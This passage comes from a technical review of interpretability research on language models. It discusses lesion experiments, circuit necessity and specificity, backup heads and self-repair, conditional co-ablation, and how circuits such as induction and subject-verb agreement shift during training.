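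In Gemma, Llama and Qwen, lesioning the chosen layers together cut the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits, more than lesioning any of the 40 random sets did. Agarwal and colleagues treat the Qwen result for integrals as descriptive only, because its confidence interval is wide and the chosen layers did not beat the random sets on the ten cases from the earlier discovery batch.

The evidence that single heads don't matter is weaker than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues state that no head lowered the lead by more than 0.46 logits, but they also report that one Gemma head lowered it by 1.01 on the integrals they used to choose their targets. On new integrals, the largest drop for a Gemma head was 0.45. They tested only 5 to 12 heads per model, chosen mainly by how much each head contributed directly to the lead. Their results show that this ranking is unreliable. The top-ranked head in Phi had no effect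 when they repeated the lesion, and the Gemma heads that did have an effect contributed almost nothing directly.

Llama's drop on integrals, from 14.61 to 7.52, is the largest in the table, and is about 0.49 on the scale that Yao and colleagues use for necessity. The wrong sign still had a large lead, and the model's choice changed in only one of 21 cases. On determinants the drop was smaller, but 41 of 192 signs changed, compared with an average of 11.5 for the random sets. Whether the layers count as "necessary" therefore depends on whether one measures the size of the lead or the sign the model writes.

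Agarwal and colleagues interpret small single-layer effects and a large joint effect as a sign that layers compensate for each other. In Llama, however, the separate effects of the two strongest layers add up to most of the joint effect. Lesioning them separately cut the lead on integrals by 3.46 and 2.62, a total of 6.08, and the joint lesion cut it by 7.09. Several layers that each contribute part of the lead would produce this result without any compensation.

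Mistral and Phi are clear exceptions. Lesioning their chosen layers had almost no average effect, and for Phi on determinants, lesioning the random sets did far more damage than lesioning the chosen one. Even lesioning the 15 Phi layers that contributed most cut the lead by only 1.34, when the median lead was 17.8. A combined lesion, which removed the sign direction from two MLP layers and zeroed some attention heads, lowered Phi's lead by about 7 logits but did not change any signs.

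That last result suggests that attention matters in Phi after all. Agarwal and colleagues did not lesion Phi's heads as a group while leaving the MLP layers intact, because lesioning each head alone had no effect and there seemed to be no effects to combine. But single lesions cannot determine whether attention matters, because other heads may compensate for the lesioned one.

The study concludes that the layers are necessary but not sufficient, and the conclusion about necessity applies to three of the five models. "Sufficient" here means that intervening on the layers is enough to change the sign, not that the layers can produce the sign alone. The researchers subtracted the sign direction at three times its normal strength, which flipped between 4% and 93% of wrongly written minus signs, depending on the model and task, with the lowest rates in Phi.

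The same intervention also ruined 95% of the correct minus signs Llama wrote in determinants, but none of its 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore controls minus signs whether they are right or wrong.

### Damage to other tasks

A lesion can show that a circuit is necessary for a task even if many other tasks need the same components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this in five models on six tasks, including addition, the Mary-and-John task and school science questions. The researchers used a gradient-based method to select the most important 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

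Their definition of necessity subtracts the general damage that any lesion of the same size would do:

$$\text{Necessity}(C) = \frac{\text{acc}(M \setminus R) - \text{acc}(M \setminus C)}{\text{acc}(M)}$$

$R$ is a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP layers. If accuracy is 80% for the intact model, 60% after lesioning $R$, and 20% after lesioning the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. Without the control, the damage would appear to be 0.75.

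Most circuits of heads and MLP layers had clearly positive necessity by this measure, though the Boolean logic circuit did not. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. On average, lesioning a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than lesioning another task's circuit. With a second selection method, the difference was 5.4 points. A researcher who lesioned only the addition circuit and tested only addition would have good evidence that the circuit was necessary for addition, but wouldn't know that it was about as necessary for answering science questions.

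Most of the overlap seems to come from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Removing the components that two tasks shared usually did more damage than removing those that only one of them used. Addition was again different. Its exclusive components accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

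Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific. Lesioning a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 or 26.8 points more than lesioning another task's, depending on the selection method. The Mary-and-John neurons were an exception, since removing them left accuracy unchanged. But neuron circuits varied a lot between examples of the same task. With the original selection method, the task's neuron circuit covered a median of 3.9% of the neurons selected for an individual example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP layers.

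The selection method also affected the circuit more than the task did. Overlap is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. For heads and MLP layers, it averaged 0.56 between different tasks under the original method, but 0.23 between the two methods on the same task.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that two methods can find different circuits and both be right. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that solves the Mary-and-John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt when it ran alone with all other connections set to zero. Removing either circuit from the full model brought accuracy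 down to about 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. By the usual standards, each circuit was both necessary and sufficient.

Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model can no longer do the task. Either the second circuit depends on some of the 96 connections the two circuits share, or connections outside the second circuit interfere when they are active. The overlap is small, but it is about twice the roughly 46 connections that two random sets of these sizes would share.

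Evidence suggests that the shared connections matter. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits found with the penalty, but with those 11 alone, the model ranked the right name higher on over 90% of prompts. Chen and colleagues narrowed them down to three that scored 86.7%. These run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to a late attention head, and from that head to the output.

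The three connections probably don't show how the intact model solves the task. Wang and colleagues had found that this head normally works against the right name by suppressing the names it attends to. In the isolated circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every word. John appears twice and Mary once, so the head would suppress John more and leave Mary with the higher logit. If this explanation is right, a component can be sufficient for a behaviour in isolation while opposing it in the intact model.

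Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so none was necessary alone. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. This is puzzling because the connections form a chain, so removing one should already break that route.

Chen and colleagues also looked for circuits that avoid all three connections, but found none that worked well on the whole task. When they split the prompts by the order of the names, they found a good circuit for each order, and they take this as evidence that the three connections are avoidable. This is weak evidence about what the original task requires, because splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed without checking which name repeats.

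Other studies also find multiple explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on toy tasks and found that several usually fit. The paper itself tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

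### What can still be necessary

Some components may still be necessary when a model has several sufficient circuits for a behaviour. Suppose that adding a component never harms the behaviour. Removing a set of components then stops the behaviour only if the set includes at least one member of every sufficient circuit, because any intact circuit could still do the task. A single component is therefore necessary only if every sufficient circuit contains it.

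In the four-component model, the two detectors are necessary together because the model has to find the repeated name. But detector 1 and copier 2 are also necessary together, even though they do different jobs, because losing them breaks both routes. A joint lesion can therefore show that a set of components is necessary without identifying a function that the model needs.

A necessary set can also be much smaller than the sufficient circuits. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), removing 20 connections was enough to disable large circuits for animacy. However, the assumption that adding components never harms the behaviour is often false. Masiak and colleagues point out that a set can fail the sufficiency test because it contains units that suppress the behaviour, even though smaller sets within it pass. Two circuits could then each be necessary and sufficient without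 sharing any components.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reply that circuits with different connections can still perform the same computation. Niu also worked on the study by Chen and colleagues. The new study used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens generally helped with the other groups too. In the four larger models, a core shared across most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

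They also exchanged internal activations between runs with rare and common tokens, and found them interchangeable. This is better evidence of a shared computation than overlap between circuits, because the same component can do different jobs in two circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Lesions confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

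The way researchers isolate a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Most of the accuracy measured this way may therefore come from connections outside the proposed circuit.

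Their results make it plausible that copying in these models requires a single algorithm, although recovering the circuits' performance shows only that the shared core is sufficient, not that it is necessary. The argument is less convincing for the Mary-and-John circuits in GPT-2, where the shared core is much smaller and may solve the task in a way the intact model does not. Exchanging activations between those circuits would test more directly whether they perform the same computation.

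## Whether other components take over within the same run

A model that can perform a task with several circuits may not need all of them at once. Later components can also respond to a lesion in ways that offset the damage before the model predicts the next token. Researchers call this compensation or self-repair.

### A worked example

Suppose that heads A and B can both copy the right name to the output. In the intact model, A adds 3 to the logit difference and B adds nothing. Once A is gone, B adds 2.4. If nothing else affects the score:

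- Lesioning A costs 3 − 2.4 = 0.6.
- Lesioning B costs 0.
- Lesioning both costs 3.

The compensated share is the part of A's contribution $c$ that other components replace:

$$\frac{r}{c} = \frac{c - E(A)}{c} = \frac{3 - 0.6}{3} = 80\%$$

The interaction is the damage from the joint lesion beyond the sum of the separate ones:

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B) = 3 - 0.6 - 0 = 2.4$$

This is also the amount by which B's lesion effect grows when A is missing, from 0 to 2.4.

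A sweep of single components gives misleading scores for both heads. A's score is a fifth of its contribution, which ranks it below a head that contributes 1 and has no backup. B scores zero, the same as a head that does nothing.

Gradients don't reveal the backup either. Let $q$ be 1 when A works and 0 when it is gone, and let $b$ be B's activity. The score is then $3q + 2.4(1-q)b$, and its rate of change with $b$ is $2.4(1-q)$, which is zero in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activity, gradient and single-lesion effect.

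### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

To calculate the compensated share, an experimenter needs an estimate of $c$ that does not come from the lesion. The usual choice is the direct effect, the amount a component's output adds to a logit when it passes straight to the final matrix. Researchers can calculate this from an undamaged run because the residual stream is a sum. The direct effect leaves out whatever the component contributes through later layers.

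Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the lesioned head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and lesioning it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3, or 60% of what the head contributed. The result can be negative, which means the lesion disrupted later components.

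Wang and colleagues reported the first clear case in 2022, in which other heads made up for the loss of GPT-2 small's three name movers. They called these heads backup name movers, and later studies use their list of eight.

A year later, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it the start of a factual statement, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the right answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. On average, this made up for only part of the loss.

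McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, a lesion did less damage than the direct effect predicts, even though a lesion can also disrupt later components. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups, can't explain this result because Google DeepMind trained the model without it.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and the lesions in *The Hydra Effect* removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda lesioned single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They found compensation for many late heads in models from 124 million to seven billion parameters. The compensation was usually partial, so the lesion still did some damage. It also varied greatly between tokens. Other components could almost fully replace the same head on one token and not at all on another, and sometimes the compensation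 exceeded the head's original contribution, so the lesion improved the prediction. The average compensated share is therefore a poor guide to what happens on any particular prompt.

### Compensation without a backup

A lesion can have a small effect even when no other component has taken over. Rushing and Nanda describe two other mechanisms that reduce the effect.

One is normalisation. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. This step is called LayerNorm. A head that supports the right answer often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing its output makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which magnifies everything that is left:

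$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the lesioned head's direct effect. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The magnification adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been replaced, although no other component has changed its output.

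Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough indication. Some of the apparent compensation is a result of the type of lesion used. Zeroing one head in Pythia-160M shrank LayerNorm's divisor on every token they examined, while resampling the head shrank it on 91% of tokens.

In the other mechanism, the lesion stops erasure. Some neurons in late MLP layers partly cancel what earlier components have written. If a head adds 3 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2.4, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The table compares this case with the earlier example.

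| | B is a backup | B erases A's output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact score | 3 | 0.6 |
| Cost of lesioning A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cost of lesioning B | 0 | −2.4 |
| Cost of lesioning both | 3 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A's direct effect, its lesion effect and the interaction are the same in both columns. The columns differ when both components are lesioned, and when B is lesioned alone, which improves the score if B is an eraser. If B is a backup, the lesion effect of 0.6 understates how much A was contributing. If B is an eraser, 0.6 accurately measures A's net contribution, and the direct effect of 3 overstates it.

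Erasure often comes from a few neurons. Rushing and Nanda found that in Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the most important one offset at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But different neurons matter on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Lesioning the same few neurons on every prompt would therefore miss most of the effect.

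### Searching for backups after a lesion

Gong and colleagues turned the interaction into a search method, which they call conditional co-ablation. On the Mary-and-John task it works as follows:

1. Zero each of the 141 heads other than the three name movers, one at a time, and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change.
2. Zero the three name movers together.
3. With the name movers still off, zero each of the 141 heads again and measure the further change.
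4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.
5. Lesion the top eight together with the name movers.

Steps 1 and 3 measure the size of the change in the predictions, whatever its direction, so the method works without the right answer. It should also rank erasers low, because their effect shrinks once there is nothing to erase. It needs only two lesions per candidate, so there is no need to test every pair and triple of heads.

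The ranking matched the list of documented backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for a ranking by single lesions. Its top eight included four of the eight documented backups. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth, gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing rather than on damage in general. LayerNorm does not explain it either, since the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors fixed.

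This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by lesioning the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five likely backups without lesioning the name movers, and the method ranked those highly too. But a simpler method, which ranks heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the final position, achieved an AUC of 0.96 without any lesions. An experimenter who already knows the attention pattern of name movers can find their backups by observation, so conditional co-ablation is more useful when the experimenter doesn't know which pattern to look for.

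The table shows how direct contributions to the logit difference changed when the name movers were removed. The head contributions don't add up to the total because other parts of the model also contribute.

| | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

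The model lost 2.52 but its score fell by only 0.28, so about 89% of the loss was compensated. The documented backups account for only about half of that compensation. They ended at 1.68, compared with 0.39 for all the other heads combined, but the other heads started below zero and rose by just as much. Each documented backup still changed much more than a typical other head.

Part of the remaining half is probably reduced suppression, because some of the other 133 heads suppress names and have less to suppress when the name movers are off. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution grew, the top eight repeatedly included one of these suppressing heads.

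To check that the backups' response mattered, they lesioned the name movers and froze the documented backups at their outputs from the intact model. This is more precise than a joint lesion because it preserves what the backups were already doing and blocks only what they add in response to the lesion. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's own top eight heads instead lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method lowered it by 1.36. None of the gradient-chosen heads were documented backups, so a large drop from freezing does not by itself identify a backup.

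The joint lesion gives the clearest evidence of redundancy. Lesioning the eleven heads (name movers and documented backups) one at a time reduced the logit difference by a total of 0.67, but lesioning them all at once reduced it by 1.30. Half of the original logit difference remained even then, and the model picked the right name on 71% of prompts. Either there are more backups or the model has another way to do the task, so even this migration check is incomplete.

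There is less evidence that the method works elsewhere. Across four kinds of circuit in GPT-2 small, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues lesioned the main heads for continuing repeated sequences, along with ten more heads. Choosing those ten by the method did more damage than choosing them at random in all eight models, but in three models, choosing them by their single-lesion effects did even more.

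### A switch or a counterweight

Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' output in steps to test whether the backups switch on only when the name movers fail, as the word "backup" suggests. If so, gradually weakening the name movers should have no effect on the backups until some threshold.

| Reduction in name movers' output | Size of backups' output, relative to intact | Cost of lesioning a backup | Cost of lesioning a random head |
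|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backups' response is almost exactly proportional, with half the reduction producing half the growth. The backups were also somewhat active beforehand, since lesioning one already hurt performance slightly. These results are averages over heads and prompts, so they don't rule out backups that switch on abruptly at different points on different prompts.

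In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that in all self-repair, the components that seem to compensate for the lesioned one were already counteracting it, and the lesion only removes what they were counteracting. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

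The researchers then varied the signal in these neurons. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1, a neuron has its normal value. At 0, it has the midpoint between its values on the true and false statements, and at −1, it has the value from the opposite statement. They measured how much each of 81 later units (neurons or other directions in the model's weights) contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

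$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes when the signal is neutral, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$, called a counterweight, contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 units, 52 were counterweights, 16 moved in the same direction as the signal, and 13 showed no reliable slope. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could affect fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

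This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. It is weaker evidence that compensating components oppose the original one, because the definition of a counterweight also covers ordinary backups. For example, one documented backup head contributed 0.07 to the right name in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers were removed. If its response is linear, $\gamma_r$ is negative because the head contributes less while the name movers are working, but it supports the right answer throughout. The sign of $\gamma_r$ therefore has to be interpreted together with the unit's contribution in the intact model.

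Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, while heads that suppress copying did so less, until they had almost stopped. To test what triggers the backups, the paper blocks only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected backups. This did not reproduce their response, so the signal probably reaches them through other components.

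### Redundancy or dependence

Lesioning two components separately and together can show how they are organised. Suppose the intact score is 3:

| Organisation | Lesion A | Lesion B | Lesion both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: each adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Redundant: either is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Dependent: both are needed | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Hu and colleagues' motor-planning experiment in mice follows this logic. Each half of the planning area might sustain its activity alone, the halves might hold it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When the researchers silenced one half, it recovered its pattern, so the information must have survived somewhere else. The pattern did not recover after they silenced both halves, which suggests that the intact half had been restoring the silenced one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the halves are connected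 modules that are partly redundant.

The second experiment was needed to rule out a third brain region as the source of the recovery. A related experiment makes such a source a realistic possibility. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that stimulating cells in the cerebellum disrupted the same planning activity, but the activity returned quickly afterwards, even when both sides had been stimulated. The paper suggests that other cortical regions or the basal ganglia may have kept the information. If a joint lesion doesn't stop recovery, the experimenter should look for another source.

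The analogy with language models is limited because the silenced half of the mouse's planning area recovered its own activity, whereas a lesioned head stays lesioned for the whole run. Other components can replace the head's effect but not restore its activity. Comparing separate and joint lesions still works, though. Lesioning the name movers lowered the score by 0.28, lesioning their documented backups lowered it by 0.30, and lesioning both lowered it by 1.30. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 0.72, and this positive interaction points to redundancy or erasure. Redundancy is the better explanation because lesioning the backups as a group lowered the score instead of raising it.

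### A lesion that nothing offset

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports a lesion test followed by a migration check that found no strong backup from other components. The task is to predict whether a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" should continue with an inanimate cause. The score is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things.

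The researchers ranked the connections in four models with a gradient-based method, then lesioned the top 20 by replacing their values with those from the other sentence in the pair. For comparison, they lesioned other sets of 20 from ranks 21 to 200, including neighbouring ranks and 100 random samples. They then removed the top 20 and searched the reduced model for a new circuit. In the table, 1 means the model distinguishes the two sentences as well as usual, and 0 means it treats the first like the second.

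| Model | Top 20 lesioned | Most damaging other set of 20 | Best circuit found without the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.016 |

Lesioning the top 20 connections removed at least 94% of the behaviour in every model, while lesioning any other set of 20 removed no more than about 42%.

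The second search adds less evidence than it seems to, because the lesion had already ruled out substantial compensation on these prompts. If other components had compensated during the run, the lesioned model would have kept more of the behaviour. The best new circuits performed about as well as the lesioned models. The search could still have found a compact circuit that works only when the rest of the model is prevented from interfering with it, but it found none. Removing the whole original circuit, rather than just its top 20 connections, lowered the best score further, to below 0.001.

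The location of the lesion may explain why nothing compensated. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If that connection carries the wrong verb, later components may work normally and still produce the wrong answer. The result would then show that the models have no other route for this information, but it would leave open whether each later step has a backup. Lesioning a few late components would test that better.

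A failed search also cannot exclude a backup that the method is bad at finding. The paper notes that a backup might be spread over many connections, or might appear only with a different score or different prompts. One way to judge a search method is to try it on a case with known backups. When Gong and colleagues recalculated gradient scores in GPT-2 small with the name movers removed, the AUC for the documented backups was only 0.77. Subtracting the intact model's scores raised it to 0.91. Gradients in a damaged model can therefore miss backups unless the experimenter also compares them with those in the intact model. The animacy study tested its new circuits directly, but it could test only those identified by its ranking.

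### A function of the model or a by-product

It is unclear why language models compensate for lesions. Training never includes lesions of this kind, so there is no obvious reward for compensating for them. Rushing and Nanda at first thought that models were repairing themselves deliberately, but the LayerNorm result made them more cautious. LayerNorm divides by the size of the residual stream, which softens the effect of a lesion even though the division has nothing to do with recovering from damage. They suspect that other cases may also be side effects of putting a model into a state that no input would produce.

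McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the model's most likely token, and that they lower it less when an attention layer's support for that token is removed. This erasure could be useful in the intact model as a limit on confidence. It would then make lesions look less harmful without having developed for that purpose.

True backups are harder to explain as side effects. Rushing and Nanda suggest iterative inference, an idea they call speculative, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads might then be able to copy the right name, and a later head would do more when an earlier one had done less. On this account, compensation for a lesion is a by-product of the way the model corrects errors on ordinary prompts, where earlier heads sometimes fail without any intervention.

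The results from Ahmad and colleagues fit this account, since the linear responses appear within the range of values that the neurons take on normal inputs. The strength of each response also correlated with the alignment of the relevant weights (0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model), so the connections existed before any lesion. But this does not explain why training produced them. A more direct test would use unaltered prompts on which the name movers contribute little. If the backups contribute more on those prompts than on others of similar difficulty, they help the model in normal use. If they respond only to lesions, their apparent role as backups is more likely to be an accident.

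## Whether the function moves during training or retraining

Compensation within a single run of the model uses connections the model already has. Training changes those connections, so it can move a function to other components permanently. Researchers can look for such moves by comparing stages of an ordinary training run or by disabling components and continuing to train.

### Two designs

The first design uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The experimenter searches all the components at each checkpoint, without using what the other searches found, and then compares the results. If the behaviour persists but depends on different components, turnover has occurred.

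In the second design, the experimenter lesions some components, keeps them disabled, and trains the rest of the model. This tests whether the model can learn the behaviour without those components if training starts from random weights, or relearn it if training starts from a trained model.

Let $M_t$ be the model at training step $t$, $T$ the final step, and $M^{-C}_{t \to T}$ the model after training from $t$ to $T$ with component $C$ disabled throughout. The two designs then measure different quantities:

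$$E_t(C) = s(M_t) - s(M_{t,-C}) \qquad L_t(C) = s(M_T) - s(M^{-C}_{t \to T})$$

$E_t$ is the ordinary lesion effect at one checkpoint. $L_t$ is the loss that remains after training has had time to repair the damage. If $E_t$ is 3 and $L_t$ is 0, the model relied on the component at step $t$ but could learn to do without it.

Turnover is not evidence about $L_t$. Suppose head A carries a function early in training and head B carries it at the end. The finished model works without A, but B may have developed only because A had already made the function useful to later layers. If A had been disabled from the start, the model might never have learned the behaviour. And a head that carries the function throughout training might have been easy to replace. Lesioning a checkpoint can't show whether training required either head, because each could learn and influence other components until the experimenter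 disabled it.

### Induction heads that join and drop out

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, applied the first design to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, using eight to ten checkpoints per model. The function was induction, which means copying what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. At every checkpoint, Xu screened all the attention heads and counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times the baseline for other positions.

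Induction heads appeared within about the first 2% of training in all three models. But the heads that passed the screen when induction first appeared often differed from those that passed at the end of training. The overlap (shared heads as a fraction of all the heads in either set) was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. With stricter or looser thresholds, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

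A researcher who tracks only the final heads backward through training would miss much of this. Suppose heads A and B perform induction at first, and B and C perform it at the end. Tracking B and C backward shows that B was there from the start and C joined later, so the circuit seems to have grown, and A never appears in the analysis. Screening every head at both stages finds all three and shows that only one of them, B, is shared, an overlap of a third.

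The same thing happens in the real data. Each model's circuit kept changing after the first 2% or so of training, although it looked settled by then because at least half of its final induction heads had already passed the screen. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first public checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In OLMo, no heads dropped out, and the low overlap comes entirely from heads that joined later. Each final circuit has only three or four heads, so a single head can change the overlap considerably.

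A head can lose its attention pattern and still matter for the function. Xu therefore zeroed the heads that had lost their pattern and measured the change in accuracy on the induction task, in percentage points. In the table, L6H1 means head 1 in layer 6.

| Heads lesioned | When induction first appeared | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, all dropouts | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, all dropouts | −10.3 | −4.0 |
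| OLMoE, L6H1 alone | not given | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, L10H2 alone | not given | −0.3 |

Pythia's three dropouts had switched to attending mainly to the first token, and lesioning them no longer hurt induction. The same was true of L10H2 in OLMoE. L6H1 had instead switched to attending from a token to its previous occurrence. Xu argues that this is an earlier step of induction, so the head changed function within the circuit. Another OLMoE head supports this interpretation. It attended to previous occurrences throughout training and never passed the induction screen, but lesioning it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

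By the end of training, the models got only about 4% to 5% of the induction sequences right, so a lesion that lowers accuracy by 3.1 points removes most of it. A lesion cannot remove more accuracy than a model has, so Pythia and OLMoE must both have scored at least 10% when induction first appeared. Their accuracy therefore fell while the heads were changing, which weakens Xu's conclusion that the function stayed stable while its implementation moved, at least for sequences of random tokens. Each model also comes from a single training run, so other runs might lose and gain different heads.

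### A rerouted agreement circuit

Subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B is a clearer case of turnover because accuracy fell only slightly after step 2,000. Yao and colleagues tested every head at the verb's position at each checkpoint. For each of the three main heads, the table gives the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency (in their looser sense of being able to change the verb).

| Training step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
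|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The main route shifted gradually from L15H7 to L13H7, and for thousands of steps both heads carried information about grammatical number. Yao and colleagues also traced which head each neuron worked through. They replaced the neuron's activity with its activity from the sentence with the other number and measured how far the model's choice of verb shifted. They then repeated the swap while preventing it from affecting one of the heads. Any part of the shift that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the most important neurons worked mainly through L15H7, and by the end most of them worked through L13H7.

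The model kept many of the neurons that detect a plural subject while changing the head that carries the information to the verb. At step 2,000, it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. By step 18,000, 21 were enough, and 18 of those 21 were also in the final set of 31.

The leading head changed in six of ten training runs of the smaller Pythia 410M. Two of those six runs had sudden training setbacks; without them, the head changed in four of eight. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. The important head can change in other tasks too. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, lesioning one head hurt the model's ability to distinguish word senses earlier in training, while lesioning another hurt it later.

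A low score at the end does not prove that L15H7 can no longer carry number. The experimenters lesioned it while L13H7 was still working, and L15H7 is in a later layer, so it could be a backup that takes over within the same run when L13H7 is disabled. Lesioning L15H7 again with L13H7 disabled would show whether it is a backup or has stopped carrying number.

Yao and colleagues do not know why the route moves, but they suggest that the early circuit forms from features that happen to be useful and then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one. The second design could test this. If the scaffold is necessary, a model trained with L15H7 and L15H2 disabled from the start should develop the L13H7 route late or not at all.

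### A stable algorithm with changing heads

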